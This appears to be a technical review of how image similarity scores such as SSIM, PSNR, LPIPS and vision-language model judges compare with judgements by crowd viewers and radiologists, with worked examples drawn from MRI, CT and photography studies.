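Vision-language models, such as GPT and Gemini, take pictures and text as input and answer in words. They can judge images without training on viewers' choices, and users can tell them what to look for.

Sargent, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VLIC*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an original picture and two versions of it. The model described the flaws in each version, then rated which was closer to the original on a scale from −5 to 5. Because such models can favour whichever picture comes first, the researchers asked again with the order reversed and repeated the whole procedure several times. On Zhang and colleagues' patches, Gemini agreed with viewers 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for LPIPS, 68.1% for DreamSim and 74.0% for another viewer. Gemini, a general-purpose model, therefore did about as well as LPIPS, which was fitted to this kind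 of judgement, but it used far more computation per image.

Gemini and LPIPS may also work better together. Sargent and colleagues trained an image-compression program using only the comparisons on which the two agreed. In two settings, viewers slightly preferred its results to those of a program trained with LPIPS alone. The researchers also warn that software trained on a learned score can exploit its weaknesses, raising the score with little visible improvement. LPIPS is therefore a poor choice for checking pictures from a generator tuned on it.

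Newer models are still worse than people at judging similarity in one respect at a time. In Wang, Nitzan and colleagues' odd-one-out test, two workers agree 67.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 58.4% and GPT-5.4 55.5% when they rated two pictures at a time from 0 to 10. Both models have successors, which may do better.

Agreement with viewers depended heavily on how the models were asked. GPT-5.4 agreed with viewers on 73.7% of the programs' outputs when it rated each one separately against the reference, and on 77.9% when it saw the reference and both outputs together. On the rebuilt scenes, the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5, a smaller open model, agreed with viewers only 23.6% of the time when it rated the pictures separately, far below the 50% expected from chance, and 86.5% when it saw all three. Replacing LPIPS with a chatbot without testing the exact prompt could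 therefore give less accurate ratings.

### Why studies of AI-generated pictures name different winners

Aziz, Rehman and colleagues (2024, *Global-Local Image Perceptual Score (GLIPS)*) had four generators make a picture from each of 20 photo captions and used the original photographs as stand-in references. For one caption, about a woman touching her skis on a slope, the generated women differ from the photographed one in position, colour and stance, so a patch-by-patch comparison has almost nothing to match.

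The 350 participants rated each picture's realism from 1 to 5. Real photographs averaged 4.06, followed by DALL-E 2 (3.63), Stable Diffusion (3.30), DALL-E 3 (2.75) and GLIDE (2.04). The researchers converted each score to the same scale and reported its error against the viewers' ratings as a percentage. The table averages those errors over the four generators and also gives the rank correlation between the unconverted scores and the ratings.

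| Score | Average error | Rank correlation over four generators |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 46% | −0.2 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 35% | −0.2 |
| LPIPS | 28% | 0.2 |
| GLIPS, best setting | 6% | 1.0 |
| Answering 3 every time | 21% | none |

SSIM was highest for GLIDE, the generator that viewers liked least, and its converted value was 4.49 out of 5. Multi-scale SSIM looks better mainly because its converted values stay between 3.64 and 3.84 for all four generators. It was within 6% of viewers for DALL-E 2, whose rating happened to be 3.63. Rating every generator 3 would have given a smaller average error than any of the three established scores, so a small average error here is weak evidence that a score can separate good pictures from bad.

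Converting the scores introduces further error. The published conversion table puts an SSIM of 0.153 in the "neutral" band, between 2.1 and 3.0, but the results list it as 3.88.

GLIPS, the researchers' own score, outperformed the other scores by a wide margin. The researchers set the balance between its two parts by comparing the results with human ratings. A good fit is easy to reach with only four generators, and they report no test of the chosen balance on new ones.

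*Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (Aziz, Rehman and colleagues, 2024), a second study from largely the same group, covered the same four generators and found that multi-scale SSIM and CLIP were the most consistent with viewers. Viewers rated realism, image quality and match to the caption separately. They ranked real photographs first for realism and caption match, but generated images first for image quality. A score that follows image quality will therefore rank generated images above real photographs, and one that follows realism will do the opposite, so which score agrees best with viewers depends partly on the question they answered.

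Which score performs best also depends on the viewers each score was fitted to. *CLPIPS* (2026) notes that existing scores agree only moderately with people's rankings when users try to recreate a picture by rewording a prompt, and explains that general scores approximate an average viewer.

### What viewers were not asked

Learned scores are well suited to ranking thousands of photographs altered by blur, noise, compression or colour shifts by how close the public would find them to the originals. On patches damaged by neural networks, LPIPS matched a viewer's judgement 83.4% of the time, nearly as often as another viewer did (84.4%). On KADID-10k, its rank correlation with average ratings was 0.88. The results also carry over between some datasets, since DreamSim, fitted to whole generated pictures, does as well on the patches as LPIPS does. Networks trained without any human judgements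 come close, so the agreement can't be only a quirk of one group of raters. A tester doing this kind of ranking would gain little by paying people to look at every picture.

The viewers in these experiments only ranked pictures, and many of them looked at just a 64-pixel square for a few seconds. An inspector checking the snowy insulator has a different task, which is to judge whether the image is still valid.

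Suppose one version of such a square keeps a hairline crack but has a slight blue tint, and the other has perfect colour but has lost the crack. Most viewers would probably choose the second as closer to the original, and so would a score fitted to their choices. The inspector would reject the second and keep the first, so on this pair, a score that agrees better with viewers is a worse substitute for the inspector.

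Fu and colleagues kept only the image sets on which viewers agreed unanimously, because they wanted responses that need no thought. This widens the gap between the dataset and expert judgement. Spotting a crack in porcelain takes training, so a picture that one trained viewer judged differently from everyone else would have been removed. DreamSim also depends more on the colour and texture of foreground objects than on the background, which suits a picture of a dog but could lead it to miss a fault on a distant pole.

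TPIPS could in principle compare images on a criterion such as "crack in the insulator". However, its training votes came from crowd workers, and another AI model had proposed or approved most of the criteria they used. When its developers set it to compare only the number of objects, it still scored pairs of ducks higher than pairs of other things because the reference showed ducks.

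## How closely scores follow radiologists and other medical experts

Radiologists resemble the power-line inspector more than crowd workers do, because they are trained to find small faults and have to act on what they see. Most of the evidence on trained judges comes from radiologists, and much of it concerns MRI scans that software has degraded or rebuilt, for which the complete scan of the same patient can serve as the reference.

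Pryde and colleagues describe how these comparisons moved closer to clinical work. Researchers first had lay people rate photographs, then MRI scans that showed no disease, and later asked radiologists to rate the quality of such scans. Pryde and colleagues instead had radiologists make diagnoses from the scans of stroke patients.

### Ten scores and five radiologists

Mason and colleagues (2020) started with 18 clean MRI images, nine of the brain and nine of the abdomen. They damaged the images in six ways, including adding noise, blurring, compressing the file and *undersampling*, which means leaving out some of the scanner's measurements to save time. They applied one of the six, simulated patient movement, only to the brain images. They used each kind of damage at four strengths, which made 414 images, including the originals.

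Two neuroradiologists rated the overall quality of the brain images from 1 to 5, and three abdominal radiologists did the same for the others. They had first used a separate set of images to agree on what the scale meant. Mason has since made the ratings public in *Image Quality Metrics and Radiologists' Scores*.

VIF, FSIM and the noise quality measure (NQM) followed the ratings most closely of the ten scores tested. FSIM compares the edges and other distinct features of two images, and NQM estimates how visible the added noise would be to a person. PSNR, SSIM and the root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) did worse. Much the same scores did best and worst for each radiologist, so the ranking probably doesn't reflect one person's taste.

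VIF may have done well because blur and grain fit its model of image distortion. SSIM's low ranking matters more in practice because most studies of synthetic MRI report SSIM.

The radiologists in this study saw no scans with disease and judged only whether each scan looked good enough in general. Which scores match radiologists best can also depend on the kind of damage to the image. In a test on scans degraded by patient movement, SSIM and PSNR matched radiologists' ratings most closely, provided that the reference was a good scan taken without movement.

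Many CT researchers use SSIM even though they know it is a doubtful guide. Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß write in *Benchmarking deep learning-based low-dose CT image denoising algorithms* (2024) that SSIM and PSNR usually disagree with human readers of medical images, and that VIF correlates better with readers' ratings of both CT and MRI. They compared eight programs that remove noise from low-dose scans. Only three of the papers that introduced these programs had used human readers or better scores such as VIF.

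Eulig and colleagues then tuned the programs for the highest SSIM, partly because VIF takes longer to compute. They concluded that most of the programs perform about equally well and that progress over six years was marginal at best. No radiologist rated the results, because a benchmark that needed new readers for every program would be too expensive to maintain. The comparison could therefore have missed a program that radiologists would prefer.

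### Two diagnoses from the same scans

An MRI scanner measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns are present in the image, one line of measurements at a time, and a computer turns the completed grid into a picture. Recording only every second line, which radiologists call twofold acceleration, roughly halves the scan time, but software then has to estimate the missing lines.

Pryde and colleagues scanned 18 people on a small, head-only machine. Twelve had strokes that doctors had already diagnosed from CT, four had suspected strokes, and two were healthy volunteers. Two of the four suspected cases turned out to be strokes, so the readers could not assume that every patient had had a stroke.

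Each person had two kinds of scan. FLAIR, which darkens the fluid around the brain so that damaged tissue stands out, took 266 seconds. Diffusion-weighted imaging, which shows where water can no longer move freely, as happens in a fresh stroke, took 97 seconds. The researchers accelerated only FLAIR because it took longer. They deleted lines from the complete recordings to simulate accelerations of two to seven times, then filled the gaps with compressed sensing, a standard method that looks for a simple image consistent with the remaining measurements.

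With the complete version, this gave seven FLAIR scans per person, 126 in total. Three neuroradiologists read every one, always beside the unaltered diffusion scan. The researchers spread the reading over six weeks, with no more than two versions of anyone's scan in the same week, so that cases would be harder to remember.

For each set of scans, the neuroradiologists said whether they would report an acute (recent) stroke. They also graded the patient's chronic damage, the diffuse changes that build up when small blood vessels supply too little blood, on the Fazekas scale from 0 (none) to 3 (large merged areas). They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (0% confident) to 5 (100% confident), which gave 378 confidence ratings for each of the two questions. The researchers compared the confidence ratings for the accelerated scans with five similarity scores, each computed against the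 complete FLAIR scan.

| Score | Rank correlation with confidence in grading chronic damage | Rank correlation with confidence in detecting acute stroke |
|---|---|---|
| VIF | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| FSIM | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| SSIM | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| RMSE | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| NQM | 0.46 | 0.10 |

RMSE has negative values because a larger error means a worse image.

On the chronic question, radiologists' confidence held up at twofold acceleration and was significantly lower from threefold onwards. Every score fell with confidence to some degree, but VIF's rank correlation of 0.55 is still modest. If the scores and ratings followed a bell-shaped pattern, the scan with the higher VIF in a random pair would be the one that gave radiologists more confidence about 69% of the time, compared with about 66% for NQM and 50% for guessing.

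The coefficients also pool all six accelerations, so part of each correlation may only show that the score can distinguish sevenfold scans from twofold ones. They don't show whether VIF can identify the bad scans among those made at the same acceleration.

Mason and colleagues' ranking of the scores held up only partly. VIF and FSIM again came first and second, but NQM fell to last by rank correlation. VIF was significantly better than RMSE and NQM, but no other pair of scores differed significantly, so VIF's lead over SSIM could be due to chance.

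The chronic ratings also show that confidence is a limited stand-in for a correct diagnosis, so a score could predict confidence perfectly without showing that the grade was right. The neuroradiologists' confidence ratings agreed closely (AC2 between 0.84 and 0.93), but on average two of them gave the same Fazekas grade only 51% of the time, though nearly all their disagreements were by one grade.

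On the acute question, the neuroradiologists were correct every time, even at sevenfold acceleration. They gave almost every answer the top confidence rating and none a rating below 3. The scores fell with acceleration as before, so their correlations with the ratings were close to zero. The fitted curves had much smaller errors for the acute ratings than for the chronic ones, but this is not evidence of better agreement, because even a flat line can fit ratings that hardly vary.

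### Why faint lesions disappear first

Pryde and colleagues attribute the difference largely to how the two kinds of damage look. Chronic damage is spread out and only slightly brighter than the tissue around it, and undersampling errors can mask it. An acute stroke is usually compact and bright.

SSIM and PSNR compare the whole accelerated scan with the whole original, so a given disturbance lowers the score by about as much whichever lesion the radiologist is looking for. Whether the disturbance hides the lesion depends on the lesion's contrast, which the scores do not measure separately. For example, if undersampling makes the brightness of an area vary up and down by about 15 grey levels, a stroke 80 levels brighter than its surroundings is still obvious, but a patch 10 levels brighter blends in.

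The untouched diffusion scan is a second possible explanation, and this experiment cannot separate the two. Fresh strokes show up strongly on diffusion scans, and the neuroradiologists had an untouched one beside every degraded FLAIR image, so they may have hardly needed the FLAIR image to find the stroke. Pryde and colleagues say the diffusion scan probably helped, and conclude that a score should be computed on the images that best show what the radiologist is looking for. The experiment therefore supports accelerating FLAIR when a good diffusion scan is also available, but it is weak evidence that a stroke would remain visible on a FLAIR scan accelerated sevenfold if that were the only scan.

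Memory may also have helped. With only 18 people and seven versions of each person's scan, a neuroradiologist could recognise a distinctive stroke despite the gaps between batches.

If a hospital used SSIM to decide how far to accelerate its scans, a minimum score based on the chronic ratings would exclude fast scans that were good enough for detecting strokes in this setting. A minimum based on the acute ratings would allow even the worst scans, including those on which neuroradiologists had lost confidence in grading chronic damage.

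### Faster breast scans

Some of the evidence most favourable to PSNR and SSIM comes from breast MRI. In *Accelerating breast MRI acquisition with generative AI models*, Okolie, Dirrichs and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 9,549 examinations to fill in missing measurements using patterns typical of breast scans. They tested it on 100 other examinations, keeping a half, a fifth or a twentieth of the measurements.

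Two radiologists with 7 and 15 years of experience in breast MRI compared each rebuilt image with the original and rated the match from 1 to 5, where 5 was perfect.

| Acceleration | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 by the first radiologist | Rated 4 or 5 by the second radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.8 | 100% | 99% |
| 5 times | 4.0 | 88% | 70% |
| 20 times | 2.6 | 5% | 21% |

Average PSNR and SSIM also fell as acceleration rose, to about 27 dB and 0.78 at twentyfold. When Okolie and colleagues grouped the images by rating, the higher-rated groups generally had higher PSNR and SSIM. They show this in a chart but give no correlation coefficient, so it can't be compared directly with the stroke results.

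The question suited the scores unusually well because the radiologists rated how far an image departed from its reference, which is also what PSNR and SSIM measure. The agreement might have been weaker if they had rated whether they could still find a tumour. The wide range of speeds, from twofold to twentyfold, also favoured close agreement.

Even so, this is evidence that the scores can work. A team choosing between twofold and twentyfold acceleration would have made the same decision from SSIM as from the radiologists. The decision is harder at fivefold, where the radiologists disagreed and the first was more lenient. At twentyfold, the second gave high ratings more often. An SSIM threshold fitted to one radiologist would therefore not have suited the other.

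Some of the rebuilt images looked realistic but differed from the originals in their anatomy. Okolie and colleagues warn that such a model might misrepresent a malignant lesion. They found no case of this, but they had not designed the study to look for one, and they did not test whether radiologists could diagnose cancer from the rebuilt images.

### Whether networks should learn from scans or photographs

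In *Using Deep Feature Distances for Evaluating MR Image Reconstruction Quality*, Adamson, Desai and colleagues (2023) found that deep-feature distances had no clear advantage when they used networks trained on medical images, even though greyscale scans look very different from the everyday photographs used to train LPIPS.

The images were knee scans from 61 patients. Two kinds of neural network rebuilt each scan from undersampled measurements at two, four and six times acceleration. Five radiologists scored about 360 central slices from the rebuilt scans for *aliasing* and for whether the image was good enough to assess the cartilage and the meniscus, the cushion of tissue inside the knee. Aliasing is the ghost copies of anatomy that appear when the scanner takes too few measurements.

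The researchers compared five deep-feature distances. Two, including LPIPS, used networks trained on photographs, one used a network trained only on MRI, and two used networks trained on large mixed collections of medical images. In a fuller version of the work, published in 2025, Adamson, Desai and colleagues also tested VIF, NQM and the high-frequency error norm (HFEN), a simpler score that compares only edges and fine detail.

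All five deep-feature distances and HFEN followed the radiologists' scores more closely than VIF and NQM, which in turn did better than PSNR and SSIM. The networks trained on photographs did about as well as those trained on medical images. This is probably because the flaws in reconstructed knee scans, such as blur, leftover noise and ghosting, are changes in edges and texture, which a network can learn to detect from photographs. The radiologists rated image quality and did not have to say whether the meniscus was torn, so a network trained on scans could still do better on a task that depends on recognising disease.

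HFEN requires no neural network, so its result suggests that much of the advantage of deep-feature distances over SSIM may come from greater sensitivity to fine detail. Adamson and colleagues recommend reporting several scores together, including HFEN and deep-feature distances, rather than replacing SSIM with a single other score.

The best scores correlated with the average of the five radiologists' ratings about as strongly as the radiologists agreed with one another. This is a good result, but averaging five raters reduces noise enough to allow a higher correlation, so a better score is probably possible.

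Reference scans also contain noise, which could make a good reconstruction look inaccurate. To test this, Adamson and colleagues added noise to the measurements used to make their reference scans. With four times the original noise, LPIPS, HFEN and one of the medical networks still agreed with radiologists as closely as radiologists agreed with each other. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary hospital scanners, whose reference scans may be noisier than those in a research collection.

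### Synthetic bones without an original

A study of synthetic bone scans suggests the opposite about medical networks, although it used a different kind of score. In *Three-dimensional Bone Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Angermann, Bereiter-Payr and colleagues (2023) trained generators on 404 high-resolution CT scans of the forearm near the wrist. Two CT experts rated 64 synthetic scans from 1 (best) to 5, considering sharpness, contours, artifacts and whether the spongy inner bone contained repeated patterns, a typical fault of generated images.

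The synthetic scans had no originals, so Angermann and colleagues could not use a paired score. Instead, they computed a realism score for each synthetic scan, which rises as the scan's network features get closer to those of real scans. They computed it with three networks. The first was trained on photographs and processed only flat slices of the bone. The second was trained on three-dimensional medical scans. They had trained the third to predict an expert's grades for blurring caused by patient movement, using scans from the same project.

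Realism scores from the photograph network showed no clear relation to either expert's ratings. Scores from the other two networks partly separated the scans that experts rated well from those they rated badly, most clearly with the general medical network. None of the three networks matched the experts accurately. Angermann and colleagues judged this from plots of 64 scans, so the differences between the networks are uncertain.

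The two sets of results are compatible. Adamson and colleagues compared each rebuilt slice with the true image of the same knee, so a network only had to detect how the two differed. Angermann and colleagues had no true image, so a network had to represent what real bone looks like in general, and training on medical scans is more likely to help with that. Their network trained on photographs also received only slices, while the others received the whole volume, so the training images may not fully explain its poor result.

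When the original scan is available, LPIPS or HFEN is therefore a reasonable first choice, and there is little evidence that a specially trained medical network is worth the extra effort. For a synthetic scan without an original, a medical network seems the better choice, but its score should not be the only basis for deciding whether to keep the scan.

### Learning directly from radiologists' choices

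Researchers can also train a network to predict which of two scans a radiologist will prefer. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review of software that rebuilds brain scans, includes a study that trained two such networks. They predicted radiologists' choices 75.2% and 79.2% of the time, while radiologists agreed with each other 61.5% of the time.

A score that follows the majority can agree with individual judges more often than they agree with one another, as with viewers' choices between patches. If each radiologist picked the generally preferred image 74% of the time, two radiologists would agree on about 61.5% of pairs, and a network that always picked that image would agree with each radiologist on 74%. Both figures are close to the actual results.

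The radiologists chose between images that software had deliberately corrupted. As with Zhang and colleagues' retrained network, a network that scores artificial damage accurately may not be accurate on the output of real programs, so a hospital should test it on that output before relying on it.

The review covers 84 studies that reported similarity scores and 57 in which radiologists read the scans. None of them reports a rank correlation between a pixel-based score, such as PSNR, and radiologists' diagnostic assessments of brain scans reconstructed by deep learning. Existing comparisons show partial agreement that varies with the conditions. Researchers therefore routinely use PSNR to show that reconstruction programs are improving, without direct evidence that a higher PSNR helps diagnose brain disease.

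In one reader study, 66 patients had both a ten-minute brain examination and a two-minute one that used machine learning to rebuild the images. Two neuroradiologists, who did not know which examination was which, reached the same main diagnosis from both in 65 cases. They preferred the longer examination because it had less noise and geometric distortion, and the shorter one because patients moved less during it.

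A similarity score that used the ten-minute scan as its reference would have counted every difference against the fast scan, even where the fast scan was sharper because the patient had kept still. Undersampling an existing recording, as Pryde and colleagues did, avoids this problem because both images come from the same moment, but it also hides one of the main benefits of a faster scan, which is that the patient moves less.

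### High scores and missing lesions

The largest public contests in MRI reconstruction have used SSIM together with radiologists' judgement. Noordman, Yakar and colleagues (2023), in *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, report that the three programs radiologists ranked highest in the 2020 fastMRI challenge still added features that were not in the patient. SSIM for such programs can reach 0.95, but the paper suggests that disease could lie in the remaining 5%.

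An SSIM of 0.95 could come from slight smoothing everywhere or from a near-perfect image with one badly wrong area, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the image is correct. A radiologist who sees only the number cannot tell these two cases apart and could miss a serious error.

Noordman and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found no significant difference in SSIM between rebuilt images with lesions and those without. They take this to imply that SSIM is only weakly related to whether a radiologist could detect a lesion. But the same result would occur if the programs had rebuilt the lesions as accurately as the healthy tissue. To tell which is true, a radiologist would have to sort the images by whether the lesion survived, so that the SSIM of the two groups could be compared.

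## Where scores and judgements part: noise-like and structured changes

SSIM hardly differed between rebuilt brain scans with and without lesions, which is less surprising given how little a small lesion can change the score. PSNR and SSIM average over the whole image, but an expert's verdict often depends on one small part of it. A score can therefore fall sharply when every pixel changes slightly, yet stay nearly perfect when a few pixels change severely. An 8-bit greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels can illustrate both effects.

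### Grain everywhere, or one missing mark

Suppose a camera sensor adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel. The noise averages zero, is independent between pixels, and never pushes a value below 0 or above 255. The mean squared error is then 10², or 100, so PSNR is 28.1 dB whatever the picture shows, the same as after adding 10 to every pixel.

SSIM depends on how much texture a patch had to begin with. The noise does not change the patch's average brightness, so the luminance term is 1. If the patch had a variance of v, its variance with the noise is v + 100. The covariance between the two versions is still v, because the noise is unrelated to the picture. With C₂ = 58.5, the formula becomes:

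SSIM = (2v + C₂) / (2v + 100 + C₂)

In a patch with a variance of 400, such as gravel or foliage, this gives 858.5 / 958.5, or 0.90. In a nearly flat patch with a variance of 4, such as clear sky or glazed porcelain, it gives 66.5 / 166.5, or 0.40. A picture that is mostly sky could therefore score little more than 0.4, even though an inspector could still see a broken insulator through the grain.

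Painting over a 10 by 10 pixel mark in the clean image, where the mark is 80 levels darker than the surrounding surface, changes 100 pixels by 80 levels each and leaves the rest unchanged. The total squared error is 100 × 6,400, or 640,000. Dividing by 65,536 pixels gives an MSE of 9.8 and a PSNR of 38.2 dB.

In the worst case for SSIM, every window that touches the mark scores zero. An 11-by-11 window touches the mark if its centre is on the mark or within five pixels of it, so 20 × 20, or 400, positions count. With one window centred on each pixel, the mean SSIM would be 1 − 400 / 65,536, or 0.994. *What neurosurgeons need to see* (2026), which is about synthetic MRI made from ultrasound during brain surgery, uses 7-by-7 windows. At that size, 256 windows touch the mark and the mean would be 0.996.

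PSNR is 10 dB higher for the picture that has lost its defect than for the grainy picture that still shows it, so a 30 dB threshold would accept the first and reject the second. Noise with a standard deviation of about 3, which few people would notice, gives the same PSNR as erasing the mark. Painting a false mark onto a clean surface also gives the same PSNR and SSIM as erasing a real one, because swapping the two images doesn't change either score.

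Grain can still make a picture invalid by hiding a faint mark, just as undersampling can hide faint brain damage. Grain would probably hide a crack only 5 levels darker than the porcelain, and a low score would then be right.

### One set of brains, eleven kinds of damage

Dohmen and colleagues tested how scores respond to different kinds of damage. They altered each of 100 MR images of brains with tumours in eleven ways, at five strengths. Six experienced researchers helped match the strengths by eye, so that the weakest damage was hardly visible and the strongest would prevent a diagnosis. Nobody rated the damaged images individually, so the results show how strongly each score responds to each kind of damage, but not how well it agrees with radiologists.

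One kind of damage replaced part of one side of the brain with a mirror image of the other side. Since most of these brains had one tumour, this usually added a second tumour or removed the only one. The researchers also trained a program to outline tumours, then measured how much its outlines in the damaged and original images overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

The table gives medians over all images and strengths for five of the eleven kinds of damage. For LPIPS and DISTS, a higher value means the images are less alike.

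| Damage | SSIM | Complex-wavelet SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | DISTS | Overlap of tumour outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.98 | 31.5 dB | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 1.00 | 38.3 dB | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Whole image shifted | 0.72 | 0.65 | 21.2 dB | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Local warping | 0.92 | 0.96 | 30.9 dB | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Mirrored tissue | 0.95 | 0.92 | 30.8 dB | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

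SSIM was much higher for brain images with mirrored tissue (0.95) than for noisy ones (0.58), but the tumour outlines were worse on the mirrored images (0.71 against 0.86). PSNR was about the same for both. Mirroring affected PSNR more than erasing a mark would, because the replaced area was often large.

A companion paper, *Five Pitfalls When Assessing Synthetic Medical Images with Reference Metrics* (Dohmen, Truong and colleagues, 2024), lists five common mistakes in using such scores: rescaling pixel values carelessly, comparing images that do not line up, counting empty background, favouring blurred images, and disregarding what the image is for. To test the effect of background, the researchers replaced the lower half of each brain image with a mirror image of the upper half. They then computed the scores on the whole image, a slightly cropped version, a box around the brain, and the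 brain alone. Similarity fell as they removed more background, because matching black pixels count as perfect agreement. If matching background fills 60% of a scan and the brain averages an SSIM of 0.80, the whole scan scores 0.92. Their experiment on rescaling confirmed that the choice of normalisation can noticeably change the score of the same pair of images.

### Noise that leaves the picture usable

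Two photographs of the same scene, taken with the same camera and settings, contain different random noise. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, used such pairs to find a score for testing whether their artificial camera noise looked real. They took 156 photographs of six scenes with an iPhone and two Sony cameras, at a low ISO (sensitivity) setting and six or seven higher ones.

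SSIM between two real noisy shots of the same scene was close to 0 at high ISO, which would normally mean that the images have nothing in common. LPIPS scores consistently indicated that the pairs were similar. Nobody rated the pairs by eye, but two shots differing only in grain would be equally useful for most purposes.

The formula predicts part of this result. When both images contain noise with a standard deviation of 10, each has a variance of v + 100, and SSIM becomes (2v + C₂) / (2v + 200 + C₂). SSIM is therefore 0.81 in the textured patch and 0.25 in the nearly flat one, and it falls further as the noise grows.

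The choice of L may have made the result more extreme. Bhatt and Kaiser report PSNRs from −69 dB to below −80 dB, but PSNR cannot be negative if L covers the range of the pixel values, because the squared error cannot exceed L². They probably used an L of 1 with raw pixel values in the thousands. With an L of 65,535, the same errors would give about 27 dB and 16 dB. If they also used too small an L for SSIM, its constants would have been negligible, and SSIM in the nearly flat patch would drop from 0.25 to 0.04. SSIM does fall sharply, but "near 0" may exaggerate the drop.

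In their other test, which did not require the grain to match, they ran the same noise-removal program on real and artificial noisy photographs and compared each result with a clean, low-ISO original. On the iPhone's main camera, PSNR was 1.89 dB higher for photographs with their artificial noise than for real ones, and 5.33 dB higher for those with noise based on the manufacturer's settings. A smaller gap means more realistic noise, so PSNR was useful once the program had removed most of the random grain.

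Noise in low-dose CT scans also changes the image more than its usefulness. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) inserted artificial lesions into low-dose and full-dose scans and tested whether a mathematical observer, a program that imitates a reader looking for a known shape, could detect them. For the most visible lesions, the observer's detectability index, the gap between its average responses with and without a lesion, measured in standard deviations, was 6.18 on full-dose scans and 6.06 on low-dose ones, about 2% lower. Lesions this visible would be hard to miss on either scan, so the result is weak evidence about faint ones.

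Comparing images at several sizes reduces the effect of noise on SSIM. Halving the width and height replaces each block of four pixels with its average, which cuts the noise variance from 100 to 25. SSIM in the nearly flat patch then rises from 0.40 to about 0.73, and to 0.91 after another halving. In Dohmen and colleagues' tests, noisy images had a median score of 0.92 with multi-scale SSIM and 0.58 with ordinary SSIM. The same averaging weakens a hairline crack, so a tester who switches to multi-scale SSIM to tolerate noise also gives fine detail less weight.

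Haque, Murshed and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure*, took this approach further by comparing only the layout of a scene. Their score, SCSSIM, divides a picture into rectangles along its strongest horizontal and vertical lines, with up to 64 cuts, and checks how well the cuts from one picture fit the other. They compared a photograph of water, trees and sky with three altered copies and two unrelated photographs. They converted LPIPS into a similarity, so higher values mean more alike throughout the table.

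| Picture compared with the original | SSIM | Multi-scale SSIM | LPIPS | CLIP | SCSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Blurred copy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Copy turned by 90° | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Unrelated photograph A | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated photograph B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

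SSIM was lower for the noisy copy than for either unrelated photograph. SCSSIM separated the copies with an unchanged layout from the rest, and on the other Kodak test photographs it also stayed high until the noise or blur became extreme. But a layout score is designed to leave out small objects and local texture, so a missing crack would not lower it much. Haque and colleagues used no human judges, and whether the layout has changed is only part of whether a picture is valid.

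### Shifts and rotations

A 256-by-256 photograph might show a utility pole that runs the full height of the image and is 80 levels darker than the plain sky behind it. If the camera moves so that the pole appears two pixels to the right, two columns of pixels at each edge of the pole change by 80 levels. Four columns out of 256 with a squared error of 6,400 give an MSE of 100, so PSNR is again 28.1 dB. The shift lowers PSNR as much as covering the whole picture with grain, and by 10 dB more than erasing the defect.

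Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, tested whether people notice such shifts. Thirty viewers, knowing that one image might have shifted, compared pairs of 256×256-pixel images side by side and said whether they were the same. They called the pair identical 93% of the time when there was no shift, 81% after a one-pixel shift, 56% after two pixels and 27% after five. Viewers with no warning would probably have missed more shifts.

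The researchers then took the patches that Zhang and colleagues had used to test LPIPS and shifted the two damaged versions in each set by one to three pixels, leaving the reference in place. They counted how often a score changed its choice of the closer version. The table gives the results as percentages for two patch sizes.

| Score | 64-pixel patches, shift of 1 | 64-pixel patches, shift of 3 | 256-pixel patches, shift of 1 | 256-pixel patches, shift of 3 |
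|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12.3% | 28.8% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 3.2% | 13.7% |
| Complex-wavelet SSIM | 11.3% | 23.2% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| DISTS | 5.6% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| LPIPS | 6.8% | 9.7% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5% | 6.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found the same difference in another way. Shifting these patches by two pixels lowered multi-scale SSIM's agreement with viewers by more than 7 percentage points but hardly changed that of the deep scores. The comparison assumes that viewers would make the same choices after the shift. Ghildyal and Liu's viewers often noticed a two-pixel shift, but that does not show that it would change which picture they judged closer.

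Ghildyal and Liu developed the shift-tolerant LPIPS in the table. They changed how the network reduces image size from layer to layer, mainly by smoothing before it discards pixels. On ordinary photographs, its agreement with viewers was almost the same as that of an ordinary LPIPS they retrained (70.5% against 70.7%).

Evidence for complex-wavelet SSIM, the usual recommendation for misaligned scans, is mixed. Dohmen and colleagues found it fairly insensitive to a shift of 1% of the image width (2.4 pixels), while most other scores dropped clearly. Larger shifts lowered it strongly. In Ghildyal and Liu's test, its rankings changed nearly as often as SSIM's. DISTS did well in both studies. Aligning the images first is more direct, but moving an image by a fraction of a pixel requires estimating values between pixels, which can blur it slightly.

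Software that renders a scene from a viewpoint nobody photographed often gets the camera position slightly wrong. In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) cropped 1, 2, 5 or 10 pixels from every edge of about 2,000 photographs and compared the results with the originals. PSNR and SSIM fell sharply after a few pixels, and DreamSim changed least.

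Local warping is a more serious problem for medical use because it can change the shape of a tumour. In Dohmen and colleagues' tests, even the strongest warping lowered most scores less than the weakest shift did. A score can therefore penalise a harmless misalignment more than a distorted organ.

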